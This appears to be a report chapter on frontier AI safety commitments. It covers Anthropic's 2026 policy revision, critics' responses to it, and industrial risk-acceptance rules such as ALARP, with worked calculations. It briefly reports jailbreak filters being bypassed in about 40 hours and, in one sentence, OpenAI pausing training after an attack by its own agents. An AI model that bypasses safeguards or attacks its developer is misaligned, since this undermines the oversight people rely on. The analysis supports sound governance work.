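A developer that describes a weak commitment as a first step should be able to say when the next step is due. A date is easiest to check. A trigger can also work if outsiders can tell when it has occurred, as they could with the tests OpenAI used for Astra. A doubling in the speed of AI progress is a poor trigger because the company that has to act is also best placed to dispute the measurement.

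The developer should also name what will replace the temporary measure. OpenAI and Transluce have said they intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect releases. By March, anyone will be able to ask whether it has started. OpenAI also expects its relationships with assessors to deepen, but that gives people much less to check.

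A developer that misses the date should face a consequence, such as having to delay a release, pay a fine or at least publish an explanation. Outsiders also need enough access to find out whether it has complied. They need the right to report what they couldn't see, too. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement with OpenAI. If an assessor has to keep quiet about the limits of its access, the public may mistake a narrow inspection for a thorough one.

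Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 did well on most of these points. It had a clear trigger and a named successor, and the company had said it would pause if it couldn't keep up with its safety procedures. But Anthropic could delete the promise with its own board's approval, and did so two months before launching its first model under ASL-3. The independent audits in Illinois don't begin until 2028, a long delay by this industry's standards, but a developer that wants to postpone them further will have to persuade the legislature.

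## When a developer withdraws a commitment: Anthropic's 2026 revision

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a much bigger promise than the one about ASL-4. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop, unless it used the escape clause. In Version 3.0, the company promises only to delay in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

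### What Anthropic dropped, kept and added

Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, compared the old and new texts. These are the main differences.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Anthropic pauses, unless it uses the escape clause | No general promise to pause |
| ASL-3 protections | In force | Still in force, whatever competitors do |
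| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher tier | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Safeguards for later capability levels | ASL-4 and above, mostly undefined | A "strong argument" for safety, recommended for the whole industry |
| Models that can do an entry-level researcher's work | A written case that Anthropic has made the risk acceptable | No separate case required |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed without explanation |
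| Risk Reports | None | Every three to six months |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | Public goals that don't bind the company |

Anthropic now lists its own plans beside the measures it thinks the whole industry would need to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. The gap between the two is widest for AI that could automate the work of a top research team. Anthropic's own plan includes exploring unconventional security methods and keeping central records of all critical development work so that AI can search them for signs of trouble. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry. Each developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither its own staff, up to the chief executive, nor even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe.

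Anthropic has therefore published an ideal alongside its plan, so a critic can measure the company's shortfall against its own ideal. Anthropic promises to discuss the gap in its Risk Reports, hoping that publicity will help change government policy.

In each Risk Report, the company must describe the threats it considered, the evidence about its models' abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and admit any Roadmap goals it has missed. The reports also cover models that Anthropic uses internally if they could pose significantly more risk than its public ones. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

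The Roadmap sets goals in security, alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend), safeguards against misuse, and policy. Anthropic promises to report openly on its progress and to avoid lowering goals merely because it couldn't reach them.

### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic said that some of what it had hoped for in 2023 had happened. The policy had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

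But Anthropic had also hoped that it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold, and that the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models were in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. The large trial it supported was also inconclusive, partly because such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

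Governments had also moved slowly, and Anthropic doubted that it could build the safeguards for the highest levels on its own. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

### Karnofsky's case for achievable goals

Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and took significant responsibility for it. He denied that a sudden rise in risk or a recent loss of hope in regulation had prompted the revision. He supported it mainly because he thought the old policy was badly designed. Anthropic had chosen goals by asking what would make the risk low, and some of those goals were far beyond what the company could achieve in time.

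He argued that a public goal works best if it is ambitious, achievable and very likely to be worth achieving. He wrote that a runner who tries to beat their own record will finish faster than one who tries to beat the world record. His evidence is his own account of what happened inside Anthropic.

Karnofsky's best example is protection against *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to give forbidden answers. Engineers had to build filters into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners selling Anthropic's models ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes that without something like the RSP, some teams would have done their part and others wouldn't, which would have left the models easy to trick. He remains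 unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that the protections would delay a serious attacker. He guessed that someone could get past those on any company's model in about ten hours, though he had spent only about five hours thinking about it. A tester whose team had bypassed Anthropic's biology filters estimated that this took about 40 hours, and said the weakness had since been fixed. Either is a short time compared with building a weapon, although someone who has to make many attempts is easier to catch.

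Karnofsky considered the security work a mixed result. Employees disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it had to stop even skilled colleagues with authorised access from stealing the model weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably meets even without the limits on outgoing data that took so much effort.

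Preparation for ASL-4 went worst. The goals were so daunting that the urgency of the earlier work disappeared. Staff could try long shots, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down. He didn't think the company had made any unreasonable judgments as a result, but he disliked the incentive.

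This testimony is useful, but it comes from the person who led the change, and we can't compare the outcome with what would have happened had Anthropic kept the old policy. His success story is also awkward for his argument, since he calls jailbreak protection achievable partly because Anthropic achieved it. When he promoted the first RSPs, he thought some goals that looked impossible might turn out to be possible, and a company that sets only goals its staff already believe in would miss those.

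The pressure on risk assessment is easier to believe, because the company was judging its own models and a finding of danger would have been very expensive. A company can reduce that pressure by removing the consequence of such a finding, or by letting an outsider decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky wanted outside review but thought it was too new, and the stakes too high, for Anthropic to make it compulsory at that stage. Anthropic also still has commercial reasons to play down risk, since customers and regulators will read the Risk Reports.

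He also explained why Anthropic dropped the old promise instead of keeping it until it had to use the escape clause. He expected that using the clause wouldn't cause the alarm it was meant to cause, and that other companies would learn they could drop a promise as soon as it became inconvenient. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would make the company look "deluded and over-alarmist" and encourage its rivals. He also thought a company near the front of the race is better placed to propose that everyone slow down. He accepted that pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances, but had very little confidence that anyone could define them in advance.

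### Promises that other people relied on

Many critics agreed that the old policy couldn't work. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Habryka's view that the policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic should never have published it. Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its word.

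He said so because Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Some said that the company was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers.

The best public record is an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that it was hard to take such a critic seriously. After the revision, he explained that he had meant only that the text stated the conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them. That is a fair reading of his words, but it doesn't answer the critic's question. Someone who asks when a company will pause wants to know what the company will do, including whether it will rewrite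 the rule first.

The wording also changed more than you would expect from the company calling it a "living document". As thezvi points out, the 2024 escape clause let Anthropic respond if a careless competitor was at a dangerous threshold, whereas the company is now prepared to reach one first.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance, accused Anthropic and its staff of using the old commitments to dismiss critics and to recruit people who cared about safety. He thought they had also used them to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to harder rules. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted that the RSP had played some part in recruitment. He disputed the point about regulation, saying the aim had been to show that such commitments worked so that governments could adopt them. Thomas preferred the new policy, but said the company's text and many employees,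 himself included, had made the old one sound much firmer than it was, and that this deserved criticism.

For thezvi, it was the second such disappointment. Many people had believed that Anthropic wouldn't advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and had decided whether to support the company partly on that basis. Anthropic then advanced the frontier, and people heard that it had never strictly promised not to. In the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concluded that the company now had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. He still thanked it for admitting this openly and in advance.

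Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on public risk reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect. Without thresholds that stop development, he worried, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

Habryka drew the broadest conclusion, that people worried about AI should now campaign for direct limits instead of conditional commitments. By his rough estimate, they had moved about 60% of their talent and money into those commitments and the tests that were supposed to trigger them. Karnofsky answered that he had seen even less political appetite for an immediate slowdown, and that much of the work on testing had started earlier and had other uses.

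### Approval with conditions

Williams and Freund began with a "rather negative" view of the revision and became more positive after studying it. They thought Anthropic's argument about competitors was largely right and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing protection and that outsiders could judge the Roadmap's specific goals more easily than an undefined ASL-4.

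They still thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff or level of spending for its Roadmap goals, or a requirement that its board approve the release of any model above a certain capability. They disliked that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress. And if only governments can solve the problem of competition, they argued, Anthropic should be pressing harder for strong regulation. They concluded that the revision's overall value would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies responded.

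The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index raised Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks despite the withdrawal, but they still want the company to restore its commitment to pause.

### How Anthropic has carried it out

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without restoring the general promise. Some of the changes made the policy stricter. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers, and since July, Anthropic has had to disclose each time it removes something from the public version of a Risk Report.

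Other changes are harder to classify. The February threshold for novel weapons covered models that could significantly help, for example, a team with moderate resources and expert support. Since May, a model has had to be able to replace a scarce specialist, which is a higher bar. But the weapons now need only be capable of damage comparable to that of COVID-19, rather than "far beyond" it, which is a lower bar.

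In July, Anthropic also loosened a commitment. It had originally promised to share full Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance, and relied on employees to object if the public version hid too much. It now promises to show the full text to at least 200 employees and a version with minimal cuts to the rest. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows.

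On 2 April, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two of the Roadmap's goals. It had chosen and started two "moonshot" security projects and finished an internal report on how changing the way it keeps data could improve its safeguards. These were modest achievements, because starting projects and writing a report don't reduce risk by themselves.

The later ones are more substantial. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists the company's internal testing goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was to become better at finding jailbreaks than the hundreds of outsiders who look for them for rewards. On 19 October, Anthropic (2026) judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of its first moonshot goal. It had built a prototype of how its main systems and ways of working would look under extreme security. The prototype does not protect anything yet, but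 it may show which security measures the company could tolerate.

This supports Karnofsky's claim that public goals get work done. It doesn't show that the goals were ambitious, because a company would also meet most of its goals if they were easy. Finishing three months early could mean that the team worked fast or that the target was easy.

### The wider retreat from pause pledges

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would copy the withdrawal without copying the new reports. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers did find that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated from their own pause commitments.

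Anthropic's revision can't explain all of this, because OpenAI's competitor clause and Meta's definition of a critical model both date from the first half of 2025. Anthropic may still have made later changes easier to defend, since it was the first company with such a policy and had a reputation for caution. It had also broadened its own escape clause before OpenAI or Meta acted.

A company with a weaker pledge may still pause training. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, though an attack by its own agents had given it a strong reason to act. In April, thezvi wrote that he placed more hope in a company taking a stand now than in its promise to take one later.

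### One revision, three verdicts

Suppose a developer's next model would carry a 1% risk of catastrophe if the developer followed its old policy in full and paused until its safeguards were ready. If it found a way round the policy and went ahead, the risk would be 7%. Under the new policy, it would go ahead openly, but its more realistic goals would lower the risk to 6%. The highest acceptable risk is 0.1%.

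Suppose also that there was a 5% chance that the developer would have paused. The expected risk under the old policy was then 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 7%, or 6.7%.

| The new policy compared with | Risk in the comparison | Risk under the new policy (6%) |
|---|---|---|
| The old text, kept in full | 1% | 5 points higher |
| Likely conduct under the old text | 6.7% | 0.7 points lower |
| The highest acceptable risk | 0.1% | 5.9 points higher |

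Someone who compares the two texts will call the revision a serious retreat. Williams and Freund reached a milder view, partly because they compared the revision with what Anthropic would probably have done otherwise. Anthropic fails the third comparison, the distance standard, both before and after the revision. Karnofsky wouldn't dispute that, because he never believed voluntary policies could make the risk very low.

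The choice between the first two comparisons depends on the chance, k, that the developer would have paused. Under the old policy, the expected risk is k × 1% + (1 − k) × 7%, which equals 6% when k is one in six. If the developer was more likely than that to have paused, the revision raised the risk.

People who knew Anthropic well disagreed about k. Hubinger had once predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would eventually force a pause. Habryka opened a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%. But Anthropic had already withdrawn the promise by then, so the price is poor evidence of what the company would have done if the promise had stayed in place. Karnofsky didn't believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

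The verdict also depends on whether the new goals work. If they achieved nothing and the risk stayed at 7%, the revision would have given up a small chance of a pause for no benefit. But Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe by letting careless competitors take the lead. If the total risk to the public would have been 7% even with the pause, the new policy is better than the old one would have been if kept in full. Critics who want the pause back have to answer that argument as well as the charge that Anthropic would never have paused.

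### What a broken promise costs

None of these comparisons includes the effect on trust. A company can lower R1, the risk that remains, while making its next promise less believable. People may also have given something up in return for the old promise, such as a job elsewhere or a campaign for stricter rules, and they don't get it back when R1 falls.

The calculation can include some of this harm. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leading developers will one day agree to pause together, and that a joint pause would cut the risk by 4 percentage points. If the revision makes competitors and governments doubt Anthropic's word, and the chance of an agreement falls to 10%, the expected loss is 0.4 points, more than half of the 0.7-point gain. If the chance falls to zero, the expected loss is 0.8 points and the revision does net harm.

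The withdrawal should again be compared with what would have happened otherwise. If Anthropic was very likely to break the promise anyway, it would have lost trust later, and probably more if it had quietly changed the rule just before a release. Thezvi thought an open withdrawal showed more integrity than a silent breach. Much of the damage therefore comes from making a promise in 2023 that sounded firmer than it was, and from not correcting people who took it literally.

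Karnofsky worries about the opposite danger, that companies will promise less and keep rules that don't work if people treat every loosened commitment as dishonourable. He said he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had known how hard it would be to revise. He wanted people to judge a change by whether it is good, without assuming from the start that loosening a commitment is wrong.

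Thezvi answered that public anger enforces voluntary commitments. If breaking a promise has no consequences, a company has little reason to keep it once doing so becomes difficult, and outsiders have little reason to rely on it. This seems right, but it also means the penalty falls only on companies that made a promise. One of his readers complained that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking its word than they punished OpenAI for caring less about safety in the first place.

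A developer can avoid some of this conflict by stating at the start what would make it change its mind. Thezvi advised that a company whose commitment depends on other companies should say so. People can then decide how much to rely on the commitment, and they have less reason to feel deceived if the condition fails.

Williams and Freund expect Anthropic to regain trust only if it follows through on the new policy. Thezvi set a harder test, promising to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and significantly harmed its own interests by doing so. Late in 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks, which is very short compared with the pause of several years that Karnofsky thinks the old policy might eventually have required.

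## Rules that combine a risk limit with a duty to improve

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced a promise to keep risk acceptably low with goals for improvement. Many older hazardous industries have to meet both kinds of requirement. A British chemical plant must keep its risk below a limit, and then keep reducing it until the next precaution would cost far more than the added safety justifies.

### Three principles for accepting a risk

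Under GAMAB, the European transport principle, a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. This is the direction standard with a minimum, because R1 must not be higher than R0. New railway signals pass if they cause no more accidents than the old ones, even if the old ones were dangerous. The European Commission applied similar reasoning to whole networks when it introduced targets to stop any member state's railways from becoming less safe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a looser variant, "globally at least equivalent", under which a system may carry more of one risk if it carries correspondingly less of another.

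European rail rules also deal with the problem of many small steps. An operator that changes part of a railway must consider the change together with every other safety-related change to that part since the last full assessment. A similar rule for AI would catch the ten releases in the earlier example, each of which added only 0.1 units of risk.

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) is the rate of death from causes inside the body, such as disease, in the age group where such deaths are rarest. Under the MEM rule, a new system may add only a small amount to that rate. If the rate is 2 in 10,000 a year and a railway may add a twentieth of it, the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for each person. Global Railway Review lists MEM among the methods for judging railway risks. MEM is a distance standard because the limit stays the same however dangerous the old railway was.

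ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") combines a risk limit with a duty to improve. The duty comes from a 1949 judgment against Britain's National Coal Board, which is quoted in *ALARP "at a glance"* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's workplace safety regulator. An owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and can leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

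The limits came later. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives these figures:

| Risk | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Upper limit for the death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| Upper limit for the death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Upper limit for an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 |
| "Broadly acceptable" risk of death for any individual | 1 in 1,000,000 |

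HSE rules out a risk above the upper limit whatever its benefits, except in exceptional cases such as a rescue by the emergency services. Between the upper limit and one in a million, HSE tolerates a risk only if the company keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically. Below one in a million, HSE usually demands no further action, although the company must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

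Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues report in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry uses the book widely. HSE calls the figures guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, a rate roughly a twentieth of the limit. The duty to improve therefore determines most of what companies must do. HSE expects every company to adopt recognised good practice, whatever its estimated risk. As well as a limit, ALARP needs a baseline for measuring further improvement, and HSE normally uses the company's present situation.

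In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but it did not intend to change the principles behind its limits.

### A worked ALARP calculation

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year. HSE multiplies the number of casualties by a cash value for each, by the yearly chance of an explosion and by 25.

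| Harm | People | Value for each (2003) | Expected cost over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

Removing the risk is therefore worth £9,283. The company can leave out a precaution only if its cost divided by its benefit is above what HSE calls the disproportion factor. This factor can be anything from 1 upwards and is higher for greater risks, but HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here. The company might have to spend up to about £93,000, and would have to justify using a smaller factor.

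This plant's explosion risk of 1 in 100,000 is already a twentieth of the 1 in 5,000 limit for large accidents, and the explosion would kill fewer than 50 people. A fixed limit would require nothing more of the company, and neither would GAMAB if older plants were no safer, but ALARP could still require it to spend £93,000.

HSE won't accept such a calculation as a justification for an intolerable risk, or as an argument against good practice unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective. It also warns that the inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If explosions were three times as likely, the company might have to spend about £280,000.

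### Probabilities that nobody can estimate well

GAMAB transfers poorly to AI. It assumes that people already accept the risk of the existing system, and nobody has established that for AI models. New trains also tend to replace old ones, while a new model often adds to the number in use.

ALARP transfers better, but it depends on estimates that AI developers don't have. At HSE's value for a death, a catastrophe that killed 1,000 people would cost about £1.3 billion. If the chance of this were 1 in a million a year, a developer using a factor of 10 would have to spend up to about £13,000 a year to remove the risk. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the figure would be about £13 million, and the risk would be five times HSE's limit for large accidents, so no cost calculation could justify it. A developer that can't tell these two cases apart doesn't know whether to buy a cheap precaution or stop.

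*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests a partial solution in which a regulator or developer first sets the highest acceptable risk. Analysts then work out how a model could cause harm, and which abilities would push the risk above that limit unless the developer added safeguards. Those abilities become the capability thresholds, and the developer relies mainly on them because it can test abilities more reliably than it can estimate risk. The risk limit still justifies where each threshold is set, and it can keep the thresholds for biology and cybersecurity at a similar level of risk.

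Developers can allow for some of the remaining uncertainty with a safety margin. The EU's code of practice requires a margin that covers, for example, abilities that the tests failed to reveal and safeguards that people might bypass. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers often omit this margin.

HSE is even more cautious. The less it knows about how likely an event is, the more it focuses on the consequences, and in the extreme case it assumes the event will happen. That assumption would rule out every AI model that could conceivably cause a catastrophe, so someone would still have to decide which catastrophes are plausible enough to count.

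A limit also gives developers a reason to produce low risk estimates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that regulators could check the estimates or require several outside assessors. For a biological attack, each assessor could judge one stage, such as acquiring the material or releasing the weapon, which would make it harder to adjust the overall estimate to get a desired result.

### Harm to outsiders and no regulator to set the limit

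An AI catastrophe could kill people in any country, including many who had never used the model. HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, and American nuclear regulators consider the population within 50 miles of a power station. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* concludes that a limit for AI may have to cover harm anywhere in the world.

When a harm is this widespread, a limit on each person's risk can be misleading. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing eight million people, about a thousandth of humanity, each person's risk would average one in a million. HSE considers that broadly acceptable for an individual, but the chance of the catastrophe would be five times what HSE allows for an accident that kills 50. MEM has the same weakness, as would the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's proposal to limit absolute risk above a baseline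 if companies calculated that risk per person. A limit for AI therefore has to apply to the whole event.

In American aviation, a government agency sets the limit for catastrophic failures at one in a billion flight hours. Britain's limits also came from public decisions. After an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and said public opinion should underlie the evaluation. HSE based its limit for large accidents on the danger from the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament had discussed reports on that danger, and ministers had judged it just tolerable after improvements.

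AI developers mostly set their own risk limits, if they set any. The same problem exists in railway engineering, where many engineers plot risks on a chart of probability against severity. In *Is it safe enough?*, van Veen (2014) points out that the people who use the chart choose its values themselves.

Risk limits in other industries vary too widely to settle what the limit for AI should be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

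Somebody also has to divide the limit among developers, and no company can do that for the others. If a government accepted a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe from five equally dangerous developers combined, each could contribute about 0.02%. If each company instead allowed itself 0.1%, the total would be about 0.5%.

### Testing a promise of outside review

A single test of a commitment can combine these principles by checking whether the remaining risk is below a stated limit, whether the commitment lowers that risk relative to a stated baseline, what peers already do, and whether the commitment leaves the developer able to take the next step.

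Suppose a developer promises to have outsiders review each model's risk report before releasing the model. Its latest report puts the model's yearly risk at 0.1%, the most the developer says it will accept. But there is a one-in-five chance that the report omits a flaw that adds two percentage points, so the expected risk is 0.5%. If reviewers would find such a flaw half the time, and the developer would fix three quarters of the flaws they found, the review would lower the expected risk by 0.15 points to 0.35%, which is still well over the limit.

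The review lowers the risk only if the developer acts on it. HSE makes the same point about frequent inspections of a critical component, which show more accurately how likely it is to fail but make failure less likely only if somebody fixes what is wrong.

The promise adds the full 0.15 points only if nobody would otherwise have reviewed the report. If the developer already invited outsiders to review two thirds of its reports, the promise would add only 0.05 points on average. Anthropic has let METR review reports when it didn't have to, so such a promise would add less for Anthropic than for a developer that had never allowed a review.

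A developer would find it hard to refuse even a gain of 0.05 points on grounds of cost. For a catastrophe that killed 1,000 people, HSE's values make that gain worth about £670,000 a year, so with a factor of 10 the developer should be willing to pay up to £6.7 million a year.

The best comparison among peers is METR's arrangement at Anthropic, under which the company can't veto what METR publishes. A developer that kept a veto would fall short of this practice, although its review might still reduce risk. HSE wouldn't treat one company's practice as binding on the others, because it looks to laws, official guidance and published standards. The EU code is closer to the kind of source HSE relies on, and it asks for outside evaluation in most cases.

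The contract largely determines whether a government could later make the reviews compulsory, or let a regulator block a release because of them. Both are easier if reviewers can give their full findings to a regulator, and harder if the contract keeps the findings secret or if the only people with experience of such reviews work for a firm that depends on the developer for other business. The developer could also weaken demand for a law by advertising its model as independently proven safe.

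On these figures, the developer should adopt the review but not release the model yet. The improvement from the review doesn't justify exceeding the limit, just as a chemical plant's benefits don't justify an unacceptable risk under HSE's rules.

### When nobody can meet the limit

Developers are likely to resist the second half of that verdict. Karnofsky's objection to unreachable goals applies to limits too. If no developer can show that its risk is below 0.1%, all of them may ignore the figure or pretend to have met it. British experience doesn't remove this worry, because HSE derived its upper limits from the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries were already doing much better.

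But without a limit, a developer can improve steadily and still be far too dangerous. Suppose its models carry a 10% risk of catastrophe this year, and it cuts that risk by a tenth every year. It would have about a 49% chance of causing a catastrophe in the first ten years, and would need 44 years of cuts to bring the yearly risk down to 0.1%. HSE's upper limit would prevent this because it applies whatever the cost, whereas a duty to take every reasonably practicable precaution wouldn't if faster cuts were grossly expensive.

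Regulators sometimes act on a danger that companies can't control. In 1967 Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because exposure to it was hard to control. With lead glazes in pottery, by contrast, manufacturers developed versions from which the body absorbs much less lead, the industry came to accept these as good practice, and the law then required them.

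HSE is also stricter about risks that people can still avoid cheaply. It advises against most new housing near a major chemical plant if the yearly risk of death there would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of its upper limit for the public. Refusing permission costs little compared with making an existing development safer. A government could likewise set a stricter limit for models not yet trained than for those already in use, so that developers would know the limit before paying for training.

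While risk estimates remain poor, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that they inform decisions but not settle them automatically. A developer that exceeded the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to stop the project. A faulty estimate then wouldn't end a project by itself, and a developer couldn't exceed the limit without anyone else knowing. A regulator would be better placed than the board to use that power, because the board is also responsible for the money a delay would cost.
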